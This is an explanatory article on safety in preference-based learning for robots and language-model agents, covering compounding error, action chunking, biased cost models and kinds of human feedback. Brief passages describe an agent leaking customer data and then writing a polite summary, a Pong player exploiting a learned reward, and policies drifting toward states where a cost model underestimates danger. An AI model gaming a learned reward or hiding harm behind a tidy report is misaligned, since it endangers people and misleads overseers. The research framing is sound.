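A chatbot can also refuse any request, and Dai and colleagues' scheme counts a refusal as safe. This is a simplification, since someone asking how to treat a burn may come to harm without an answer. Still, refusing gives the policy a fallback that works for almost every prompt and reduces only its helpfulness.

Stopping a robot is not always safe. If an arm carrying hot coffee freezes above a person's lap, the coffee stays there. If the arm stops abruptly from 0.8 metres a second, the coffee spills, and if it loses power, it may drop the cup. The robot can stop safely only from some states, so it has to be able to reach one of them throughout the task. Training that simply rewards a robot for giving up when it is uncertain could make it stop in the wrong place.

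### Do two-stage methods fail on long control tasks?

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) argue in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that methods like Safe RLHF suit bandit problems but not long continuous control tasks. These methods first learn reward and cost models, then optimise a policy against them. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in the two models accumulate over a long task and damage the policy, so they propose learning the policy directly from the feedback.

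One adaptation of Safe RLHF performed poorly in their experiments. They trained reward and cost models on simulated feedback, then passed them to CDT, an algorithm that learns a policy from recorded data under a cost limit. The resulting policies exceeded the limit on 12 of the 17 simulated tasks for which the paper gives detailed results.

The explanation for those failures is less certain. Gong and colleagues also ran CDT with the true rewards and costs, which removes errors from the learned models, and it still exceeded the cost limit on 10 of the 17 tasks. The table shows the average cost in each group of tasks, scaled so that the limit is 1.

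| Simulated tasks | CDT with true rewards and costs | CDT with learned models |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (10 tasks) | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| BulletGym (4 tasks) | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| MetaDrive (3 tasks) | 0.60 | 1.28 |

The learned models made the average worse in all three groups, most clearly in the driving simulator MetaDrive. But on six individual tasks, the policy had a lower cost with learned models than with the true signals. Much of the trouble in SafetyGym therefore seems to come from CDT or the recorded data.

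The accumulation of errors plausibly explains Gong and colleagues' results, but this has not been shown, because none of this evidence isolates the effect of the horizon. An experiment that did so would lengthen the task while keeping the errors of the reward and cost models fixed. Gong and colleagues instead varied the length of the segments that received feedback and the amount of data. Two-stage learning can work in control, since Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots earned close to the task reward achieved with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, that team kept collecting comparisons during training and did not impose a safety limit.

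### Text is also a sequence

A language model writes its response one token at a time, so even a single reply involves many decisions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The paper notes a mismatch in standard RLHF, where the reward model treats the whole response as one action but the reinforcement learning algorithm optimises it token by token.

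Some of these sequences are longer than robot tasks. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a mathematics competition, nearly three times the 8,000 steps in π0.7's vegetable-peeling example. The number of steps alone therefore cannot distinguish the two settings.

The more important difference is what each step does. Rafailov and colleagues write the transition as

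$$s_{t+1}=s_t\,|\,a_t$$

where the bar means "followed by". The next state is the old text with one more token on the end. Developers know this rule exactly, the model can see the whole state, and adding a token changes nothing outside the text. A robot's next state depends on friction, sloshing liquid and other people, and reaching it may already have caused harm.

### Language models as agents

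Much of what language models now do goes beyond single responses. As agents, they browse websites, run code and edit files over many turns, and their actions have effects before the task ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training. In preference fine-tuning, the model gives one response to one prompt, and the episode then always ends. In agent training, as in robotics, the model takes many steps in an environment that changes unpredictably and that it can only partly observe.

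The safety problems are similar too. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) argues that methods designed for chatbots supervise the final response, whereas an agent can do irreversible harm earlier, for instance by entering a password on the wrong site. *SafeEvolve* (2026) adds that a privacy leak or harmful use of a tool may not appear in the final response. An agent can leak a customer's data and then write a polite summary, just as the robot can brush someone's shoulder and still deliver a full cup.

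Researchers have begun to extend preference learning to these longer interactions:

- *InterMT* (2025) uses human preferences from conversations with text and images. It compares two ways of modelling them, one based on the next turn after a shared beginning and the other on the whole conversation.
- *TurnWise* (2026) adds synthetic multi-turn conversations to the preference data for a 7-billion-parameter model. The preferred and rejected responses come from stronger and weaker language models.
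- *Learning When to Act or Refuse* trains agents to plan, check for danger, and then act or refuse. A language model compares pairs of complete trajectories, so the method needs no human safety labels for them.

The last two replace the human judge with an assumption or a model, partly because long interactions are expensive for people to assess. Credit assignment has also become more elaborate. For example, *VETTA* (2026) estimates the value of each turn and of each token within it.

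A model can get better results over a whole task without making better individual decisions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning by putting both versions in identical situations. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole. Those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% after a deliberately inserted mistake, so training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors.

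Recovery helps when an agent can rerun a failed test, but not after it has deleted a database or scalded someone. Zhu and colleagues give the same warning about irreversible actions. Their study shows that individual steps can get worse even as the success rate rises. It does not show that the trained agents were more dangerous, because it measured task performance rather than harm.

### Where the dividing line falls

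The most important difference is whether the system produces one response for inspection or acts repeatedly in surroundings that its own actions change. Comparing chatbots with robots therefore confuses the kind of problem with the medium.

| System | Length | What changes along the way | Can developers return to an earlier point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot giving one reply | Often hundreds of tokens | Only the text | Yes, nearly exactly |
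| Model solving a hard maths problem | About 23,000 tokens | Only the text | Yes, nearly exactly |
| Software agent | 10 to more than 100 turns | Files, websites, accounts | Only if they can restore the environment |
| Cup-carrying robot | 1,000 steps | The arm, the coffee, the person | In simulation, but rarely in a real kitchen |

A robot can also face a bandit problem. If it chooses one grasp from one photograph, and a person judges only that grasp, the horizon is 1 and Safe RLHF fits fairly well. The grasp can still break a glass, because even a single action in the world can cause irreversible harm.

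Software agents are more like the cup robot than the chatbot, but their developers can often run them in a copy of the real system, keep backups, or pause them while a person checks the next action. A robot moving a full cup at 0.8 metres a second needs room to stop before it can pause.

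## How do small errors grow over a long task?

Over a long task, small errors build up in two ways. In the first, called *compounding error*, a slightly wrong action takes the robot somewhere the policy's training data does not cover, where another wrong action is more likely. In the second, a learned cost model can slightly misestimate the cost of each step, and over a whole trajectory these errors may add up to more than the safety budget. The cup-carrying robot makes 1,000 decisions, so both kinds of error can matter even though neither matters much in a single decision.

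### Why losses can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose the cup robot, trained by behaviour cloning, disagrees with its human teacher on one step in 10,000, so its error rate ε is 0.0001. Engineers measure ε on recorded demonstrations, which contain only states the teacher visited. Suppose also that each step has a loss between 0 and 1, which can represent missed progress or unsafe behaviour.

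The clone does well until its first mistake. That mistake may put the arm somewhere the person never took it, and ε says nothing about how the clone behaves there. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the calculation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the robot then loses at most the H − t + 1 steps that remain:

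$$\text{expected loss} \ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\ \le\ H^2\varepsilon$$

With H = 1,000, the chance of any mistake during the trip is about 9.5%, and the sum is about 48 lost steps. The simpler bound H²ε gives 100. If the trip takes twice as long, the sum almost quadruples, because the clone has twice as many chances to make a mistake and a mistake loses about twice as many steps on average.

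Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that treating imitation as ordinary supervised learning leads to errors that grow with the square of the task's length. By contrast, an image classifier with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mislabel an average of 0.1 pictures in every 1,000, because a wrong label has no effect on the next picture.

### Expert labels on the robot's own states

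If the arm drifts a centimetre off course, a person at the controls can steer it back within a few steps. The clone may not have learned to do this, because the arm never drifted in the recordings. One remedy, used in the DAgger algorithm, is to let the robot run its own policy while an expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The error rate ε is then measured on the states the robot itself visits.

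The benefit depends on *recoverability*, μ, which is the largest extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) derives the bound by handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Let J_t be the expected loss when the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, so J₀ is the expert's loss and J_H is the learner's.

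J_t and J_{t−1} differ only in who chooses the action at step t. The choice matters only if the two disagree, which happens with probability ε_t, and a disagreement adds at most μ. Adding up all the steps gives

$$J_H-J_0=\sum_{t=1}^{H}(J_t-J_{t-1})\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mu\,\varepsilon_t=\mu H\varepsilon$$

where ε is the average of the ε_t. If one wrong action costs at most 5 steps, the bound is 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5, compared with 100 for the clone.

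This comparison slightly favours training on the robot's own states, because it assumes the same error rate ε on them as on the expert's states. The robot's states are likely to be more varied, so an error rate of 0.0001 may be harder to reach on them.

The improvement also disappears if mistakes are irreversible. If the robot drops the cup early in the trip, even an expert can't complete the delivery, so μ can be as large as H and the bound returns to 100. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learner can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert while it acts. Their hardest problems contain states the learner has never seen, where it doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads.

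### When the horizon drops out

Most robot developers still use behaviour cloning, and it often works better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, offer a possible explanation. They studied the usual version of cloning, which maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, and proved that the clone's expected shortfall in reward satisfies

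$$\text{shortfall}\ \le\ \frac{8\,R_{\max}\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, R_max is the largest possible total reward, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon does not appear in the bound. Suppose the algorithm chooses among a million policies, the robot earns a single reward of 1 for delivering the cup, and δ is 0.05. Then about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, whether the trip takes 100 steps or 10,000.

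The proof counts mismatched trips instead of mismatched steps. A trip is mismatched if the expert and the clone, starting from the same state, ever choose different actions. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a mismatch is the same whichever of them is in control. A trip without a mismatch earns the same reward as the expert's, and a mismatched trip loses at most R_max. Maximising the log-probability of whole demonstrations makes the chance of a mismatch fall in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how long the demonstrations are.

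The older analysis estimated the chance that a trip contains a mistake as H, the number of steps, times ε, the error rate per step. This estimate is too high when mistakes come in clusters. If trips last 1,000 steps and the clone disagrees with the expert on ten steps of one trip in 100, ε is 0.0001 and Hε is 0.1, but only 1% of trips contain a mistake.

Several conditions have to hold:

- The candidate policies must include the expert's own policy.
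- The total reward must not grow with the length of the task. If every step can earn up to 1, R_max equals H and the bound grows linearly.
- The clone must use the same parameters at every step, as neural-network policies normally do. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth can return.
- The expert must always choose the same action in the same state. If the expert varies and every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H².

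Human demonstrators will often break the first and last of these, because they vary from one attempt to the next and may use information that the robot's cameras miss. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the expert sees more than the learner and the surroundings change randomly, some imitation error can remain however much data there is.

Foster and colleagues also tested their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game BeamRider. With rewards scaled to a fixed total, the clone's shortfall stayed flat or fell slightly as the task got longer. The experts in these tests were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably more consistent than people.

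### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when a policy is trained to imitate demonstrations, its error during a task can be exponentially larger than its error on those demonstrations (*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*).

Suppose a robot's arm is 1 mm off course and the deviation grows exponentially, by 1% a step. After 500 steps, or 10 seconds, the arm is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 mm off course. If it was meant to pass 15 cm from the seated person and drifted towards them, it would pass about 5 mm away. If the deviation instead shrank by 1% a step, it would be less than 0.01 mm after 500 steps.

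Surprisingly, the theorem shows that errors can grow exponentially even in *stable* systems, where the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially if nobody interferes. It applies to "simple" clones, whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, depend on nothing earlier, and include no randomness except noise that is the same in every state. For any algorithm that produces such clones from recordings alone, there is a stable system in which the error during the task grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᴴ, up to a cap. This covers offline reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning. In unstable systems the factor can be 2ᴴ, whatever kind of policy the algorithm produces.

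The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the paper's parameters, a sideways deviation x changes in a single step as follows:

$$\text{system A: } x\to(1.2+a)\,x \qquad\qquad \text{system B: } x\to(-0.95+a)\,x$$

The number a is the strength of the policy's correction. The expert for system A uses a = −1.2 and the expert for system B uses a = 0.95, so each removes a deviation in one step. But the relevant demonstrations never contain a sideways deviation, so they cannot be used to determine which system the clone is in. If the clone uses the wrong expert's correction, the deviation more than doubles at every step. The best compromise is a = −0.125, but the deviation still grows by 7.5% per step in both systems, so a 1 mm error becomes 37 mm after 50 steps.

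A clone that did nothing would avoid this, because both systems are stable when left alone. But it would not reproduce the demonstrations, and copying the demonstrated actions cancels an effect that was keeping system A stable. The initial deviation comes from another part of the task, where the clone can only approximate the curved function it has to learn.

Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this kind. During one training run, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while its error when controlling the system rose. An engineer monitoring only the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving.

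### How the two theorems fit together

The theorems measure error differently. The horizon-free result requires the clone to match the expert's actions exactly on most trips. That is reasonable when an action is a word or a button press. With continuous actions, commanding 0.2001 metres a second instead of 0.2 counts as a mistake, and the clone will make one at nearly every step. The error rate is then close to 1, and the bound is not useful.

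Simchowitz and colleagues instead measure the distance between the two actions. In one of their examples, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the clone receives more data, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding the actions to a fixed list makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can themselves grow exponentially.

| Setting | Measure of error | Growth with the horizon |
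|---|---|---|
| Behaviour clone, worst case | Chance of a wrong action in the expert's states | Up to H²ε |
| Expert labels on the robot's own states | Chance of a wrong action in those states | Up to μHε |
| Log-probability cloning, under the four conditions above | Difference between whole-trajectory distributions | None |
| Simple clone with continuous actions, stable system, worst case | Distance from the expert's action | At least in proportion to 1.05ᴴ, up to a cap |
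| Any learner with continuous actions, unstable system, worst case | Distance from the expert's action | At least in proportion to 2ᴴ, up to a cap |

Exponential growth is therefore possible in continuous control but not inevitable. Foster and colleagues saw no sign of it in Walker2d, which has continuous actions. A robot developer needs to know whether a particular arm, controller and policy together amplify small deviations or damp them, and the demonstrations alone may not show this.

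### Ways to avoid exponential growth

More varied demonstrations can slow this growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the clone's error grows at most linearly with the horizon if the expert's recordings are spread smoothly around the usual path and the expert's own corrections keep the system stable. Such recordings contain examples of how to correct small deviations.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to collect such data. The robot adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands but records the commands the expert intended. Training then mixes these recordings with undisturbed ones. On two simulated walking and running robots, enough noise improved the clone about as much as methods that keep returning to the expert for more labels. In the kitchen,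 this would mean disturbing the arm while it carried a full cup, so it would be safer to use cold water and have nobody in the chair.

Another approach is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and the robot carries out several of them before it observes again. π0.7 executes 15 or 25 steps at a time. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without the policy's corrections. A robot arm often meets this condition when the policy sends it target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them.

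Executing actions in chunks can keep small errors from growing. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 1% a step on its own, but each new decision by the policy enlarges it by 10%. If the policy decides at every step, the deviation is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.99, or about 1.09, each time, so it grows. If the policy decides every 25 steps, the deviation is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.99²⁵, or about 0.86, over each chunk, so it shrinks. This doesn't help if the robot executes only the first of the 25 predicted actions, because the policy is then still deciding at every step.

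*Diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into an action over several rounds of refinement, can also fall outside the theorem, because their randomness may depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues explain this with an idealised policy that picks one of two opposite corrections at random. In one version, the right correction removes the deviation and the wrong one multiplies it by 2.1. After seven steps, an initial error of 1 mm grows to only 1.4 mm on average. But one robot in 128 picks the wrong correction every time and ends up 180 mm off course, which could endanger someone sitting next to it.

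Real diffusion policies may not behave like this. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues found little sign that the diffusion policies they trained switched between distinct options (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, 2026). In the experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloned policies on the hard system, and adding action chunking improved them further.

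### Is compounding error the reason chunking works?

Chunking clearly helps robots that learn from people, but evidence from 2026 suggests that reducing compounding error is only part of the reason. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on a simulated robot that picks up a table leg and screws it into a tabletop. If long chunks help by limiting compounding error, they should be less necessary when that error is reduced in some other way.

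The team reduced it with corrections. They ran a policy trained on 200 demonstrations, marked by hand the moment each failed attempt needed help, reset the simulation to that moment, and collected an expert correction from there. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections to the training data. They repeated this separately for policies that executed 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15 steps between observations.

They did so for two scripted experts. One chose its actions from the current and previous states, which the policy could also see. The other imitated human habits such as pausing and repeatedly realigning the leg, which depended on a hidden plan or count. The corrections made the best chunk length only slightly shorter with the first expert and made no noticeable difference with the second.

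Changing the expert mattered much more. Chunks of intermediate length worked best when the demonstrations came from a person, or from the script with human habits. With the simpler script, the robot did best by observing again after every step. Zeng and colleagues argue that a policy's two recent images don't show how long the robot has been pausing, so it may keep hovering over the leg because the demonstrator hovered there. A long chunk carries the robot past the pause.

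Giving the policy more history had a similar effect. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with human habits, policies that saw 12 to 20 recent images and executed fewer than four steps at a time reached 93.2% success. The best policy that saw only two images executed six steps at a time and reached 90.6%.

Compounding error still had a visible effect when data was scarce. With 100 demonstrations from the simpler script, the best policy executed four steps at a time. This may partly explain the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues, who used 50 to 100 demonstrations and found that longer chunks greatly improved success on a tool-hanging task even when the policy saw the full state. The correction experiment also covers only one simulated task, so it does not rule out a larger role for compounding error elsewhere.

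Lazzati and colleagues tested another alternative to chunking on 90 simulated tasks. Their policy chose one action at a time, based on an observation from several steps earlier, and on average it matched or beat chunking. They agree that chunking reduces compounding error, but a delayed policy often reduces it enough too. They also found that a chunking policy acts like a group of policies with different delays, which makes it more robust.

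In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) disturbed single actions and tracked the resulting deviation, first while the robot replayed the rest of the chunk and then while it replanned. Neither replaying nor replanning reliably shrank the error. Most of the growth came early, so a rate measured over a few steps could greatly overstate the later deviation. The steady 1% growth in the example above is therefore a simplification.

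Longer chunks carry a safety risk because the robot moves further between observations. If the cup robot moves at 0.8 metres a second and executes 25 steps before its next observation, it travels 40 cm without responding to anything the person does. It then needs another 32 cm to stop without spilling. Unless a separate safety system watches the person, a chunk that keeps the arm on its path may also keep it moving towards someone who has just leaned forward. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Lazzati and colleagues measured this risk, since they scored policies by task success.

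### Small biases in a learned cost

Even a policy that carries out its plan perfectly can be unsafe if the plan came from a faulty cost model. Suppose people's judgements have produced a model that underestimates the cost of every step by b. Over the whole trip, the predicted cost is

$$\hat{C}(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(c(s_t,a_t)-b\big)=C(\tau)-bH$$

With b = 0.02 and H = 1,000, the model underestimates the total cost by 20 units. A trip that spends 45 steps within 10 cm of the person therefore has a predicted cost of 25. If the budget is 25, the algorithm accepts a policy whose true cost of 45 is almost twice the limit.

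Errors that vary randomly from step to step do less harm than a constant bias. If each error were about 0.02 in size, independent, and as likely to be too high as too low, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.6, after 1,000 steps. A bias doesn't cancel, so its total grows in proportion to the number of steps. On a task of 8,000 steps, like π0.7's vegetable peeling, a bias of 0.02 per step would add up to 160 units.

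The bias can vary from step to step. The model would underestimate the total danger by the same 20 units if it were perfect on 980 steps and missed the danger completely on the other 20, perhaps because the cup blocked the camera's view of the person's elbow. Those 20 steps take up 0.4 seconds of a 20-second trip, so a person checking short clips could easily miss them.

Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant per-step bias in the reward model, because the bias cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. The bias matters when whole trips differ in length. If the model adds 0.02 to every step, a trip of 1,000 steps gains 10 units more than a trip of 500, which rewards the robot for lingering beside the person.

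An engineer who knew the largest possible bias could tighten the budget to allow for it. If b is at most 0.02 per step, the predicted cost of a 1,000-step trip could be too low by up to 20, so it would have to be no more than 5 to guarantee a true cost within the budget of 25. On a trip of 1,250 steps, the allowance for bias would use up the whole budget.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A cost model can be right on average and still lead an algorithm to choose a dangerous path. Suppose the algorithm compares 100 paths past the chair, each with a true cost of 45. The model's errors on these paths are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the 100 predictions is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below 45, or about 20. The algorithm picks that path because its predicted cost is within the budget of 25, although the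 path is as dangerous as the others.

Each reinforcement learning update makes actions more likely if they led to high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so over many updates the policy drifts towards states where the model underestimates danger. It also avoids states where the model overestimates danger, so the overestimates don't cancel out the underestimates. Christiano and colleagues' Pong player exploited a similar error in a learned reward by playing endless rallies.

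Errors in a robot's actions can carry it away from the demonstrated path and into states that nobody has judged, where the cost model is least reliable. The policy and the cost model meant to restrain it can therefore fail in the same states. Some methods learn a policy directly from feedback, so there is no separate cost model to exploit, but they still depend on the same human judgements.

### From average loss to harm

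The bounds on action errors compare the cloned policy with its demonstrator, so a policy that perfectly copies a careless demonstrator has no extra loss.

These bounds also limit only an average, as a cost budget does. In the example with expert labels, the extra loss was at most 0.5 a trip. If the loss counts steps of contact with the person, this allows 500 extra steps of contact on one trip in 1,000. To keep the chance of any extra contact below 1% using this bound alone, the engineer would need μHε to be at most 0.01. With μ = 5 and H = 1,000, the error rate ε would have to be at most 0.000002, 50 times lower than before.

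Recoverability can also be misleading, because it measures loss rather than injury. A value of 5 might describe a drift that the expert corrects in five steps, or a splash of hot coffee that lasts five steps and leaves a burn. The expert can resume the trip after either one. To make the bound reflect the difference, an engineer has to give the burn a much larger loss, which raises both μ and the bound.

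With a biased cost model, even the average is unreliable. If the engineer tests the policy with the same cost model used to train it, the measured cost is 25 when the true cost is 45. The engineer needs a separate measurement to find the missing 20 units, such as the actual distance between the arm and the person.

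## What kinds of feedback can people give, and what does each reveal about safety?

A learned cost model can only be as good as the human judgements it is trained on, and each way of collecting those judgements misses some information. Suppose the person in the chair wants the cup robot's arm to stay at least 20 cm away. There are at least seven ways to convey that limit.

| Feedback | What the person does | What it reveals | What it leaves unsaid | Human time | Possible before harm? |
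|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Steers the arm around the chair | A complete way to do the task at an acceptable distance | Whether 40 cm was necessary or just convenient | The whole task, 20 seconds or more per trip | Yes |
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two clips | How the person trades speed against distance | Whether either clip is acceptable | A few seconds per pair of short clips | Yes, if the clips come from simulation |
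| Safety label | Marks a recording safe or unsafe | Which side of the limit the recording falls on | Which moment was unsafe, and why | At least the length of the recording | Yes, if the recording comes from simulation |
| Stop or takeover | Presses a button or takes the controls | That the robot's next movements looked worse than the alternative | What was wrong, and how close is too close | Constant watching | Yes, if the person is quick enough |
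| Physical push | Pushes the arm away | The direction of a better path | Whether the push went far enough | Constant watching, within reach of the arm | Yes, but the person has to touch a moving robot |
| Spoken or written correction | Says "keep away from my shoulder" | Which part of the scene matters | How far away is enough | Watching, then a few seconds to speak or type | Yes, if the robot can respond in time |
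| Stated reason | Adds "the coffee could burn me" to other feedback | Where else the same limit applies | The exact threshold | A few extra seconds | As early as the feedback it explains |

Takeovers and pushes are easy to read too much into. If someone moves the arm from 8 cm away to 15 cm, they have shown that they prefer 15 cm to 8 cm, but they may still want 20 cm. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) therefore treats the corrected path as better than the robot's planned path, but not necessarily ideal. People may also step in late or inconsistently.

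### Feedback as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put most of these signals into one mathematical form. The person picks an option c from a set of options C, and each option corresponds to a robot trajectory ψ(c). The probability of picking c is

$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here r is the total reward the person would give a trajectory, including any penalty for danger, and β measures how reliably they choose the best option. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost never make a mistake when β is very large. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

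The types of feedback differ in what the person could have done instead:

- In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen.
- In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown.
- With a stop button, they are pressing it and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to the path it had planned.
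- With a push, they are all the pushes the person could have given. The software bends the planned path smoothly so that it passes through the new position.
- With a sentence, they are the other things the person could have said, each of which fits some set of trajectories.

A safety label most closely matches what Jeon and colleagues call reward and punishment. Approval corresponds to what the robot did, and punishment to what the person expected it to do, because people tend to judge a robot against their expectations. An "unsafe" label might then mean "more dangerous than I expected", in which case someone who has just watched fifty reckless clips may label a careless one safe.

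The weakness of this approach is that the engineer usually has to guess which options the person was choosing between. For example, someone looking at their phone never chose between stopping the robot and letting it continue, but the formula counts their inaction as mild approval.

### A stop and a preference about the same limit

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to 10, 20 and 30 cm as the person's minimum distance. It assumes the person values a quick delivery at 1, a slow one at 0.5 and no delivery at 0, with 3 subtracted if the arm comes closer than the minimum. Let β = 1.

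The robot is on course to pass 15 cm from the person, who presses stop while the arm is still well clear. Stopping is worth 0. If the minimum distance is 10 cm, continuing is worth 1, so the probability of a stop is 1/(1 + e¹), or 0.27. If the minimum is 20 or 30 cm, continuing is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88.

Later the person compares two recordings. In one the arm passes at 25 cm and delivers quickly, and in the other it takes a slow detour. The person prefers the quick one. The probability of that choice is 0.62 if the minimum distance is 10 or 20 cm, but 0.08 if it is 30 cm.

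The robot updates its belief by multiplying each starting probability by the probabilities of the stop and the preference, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This assumes that the two choices are independent given the person's reward.

| Minimum distance | Initial belief | After the stop | After the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 33% | 13% | 21% |
| 20 cm | 33% | 43% | 70% |
| 30 cm | 33% | 43% | 9% |

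Suppose the minimum safe clearance for a robot could be 10, 20 or 30 cm. If a person stops the robot when it passes at 15 cm, the minimum is probably 20 or 30 cm, since 15 cm violates both. If the person also prefers a path that passes at 25 cm, 30 cm becomes less likely, though that preference alone is consistent with either 10 or 20 cm. Together, the stop and the preference make 20 cm the most likely value.

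The answer depends on the robot interpreting the stop correctly. If the person pressed the button because the cup was tilting, the robot has learned about distance from a stop that had nothing to do with distance. The formula also treats a stop as instantaneous, but an arm carrying a full cup needs room to slow down. An engineer would have to replace the "stays where it is" trajectory with one in which the arm brakes.

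Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot that asked for whichever type of feedback would be most informative. Demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

### How long should a clip be?

A yes-or-no label on a whole run gives at most one bit of information, but identifying one bad step among 1,000 takes about ten bits. Shorter clips narrow the search. If someone splits a 20-second, 1,000-step run into ten equal clips and labels each one, an "unsafe" label points to 100 steps.

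But a short clip can end before the consequences appear. A clip of the fast pass that ended as the arm started to brake would show a smooth, quick delivery but miss a possible collision about a third of a second later. A clip may also show a contact but not its cause. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot can appear competent at each step while hidden risk accumulates over the whole task.

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, so the team used the shortest clips in that range. This is a sensible way to save raters' time, but the clip length it gives doesn't depend on how long a dangerous action takes to play out.

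A person could also watch a whole run and pick out its most dangerous part. Jeon and colleagues suggest a similar, hypothetical form of feedback in which a person picks the best segment of a given length from a trajectory. A 20-second run of 1,000 steps contains 901 overlapping two-second segments, so one answer could carry almost ten bits of information. The person would still have to watch all 20 seconds, and might pick the moment of contact instead of what caused it.

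### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When each action has a predictable result, the regret of a segment σ is

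$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

R(σ) is the reward earned during segment σ, and V*(s) is the best total reward still available from state s. V* is different from the safety margin V in reachability analysis.

In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping with a scrape. In a similar case with the cup robot, a spill has a penalty of 1, hitting the person has a penalty of 10, and we ignore the reward for delivery.

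| Clip | Reward in the clip | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the arm speeds up towards the person until it can avoid them only by spilling | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B: starting from that point, the arm brakes hard and spills | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who compares total reward will choose A with probability 0.73, and someone who compares regret will choose B with the same probability. If raters judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, it may learn that spilling coffee to avoid a person is good in itself.

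To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues had online workers compare short clips from a delivery game, in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After discarding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these modestly better than total reward, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing would give 0.69. This means regret typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total reward and 50% for guessing. Regret also produced near-optimal policies more often when there were few preferences to learn from, but both methods did well with enough data.

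The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues first taught their participants the game and its payoffs. Someone who doesn't know how much distance a full cup needs to stop can't see what is wrong with clip A. *SP3O* (2026) makes the weaker assumption that people can roughly predict what the policy they are watching will do next.

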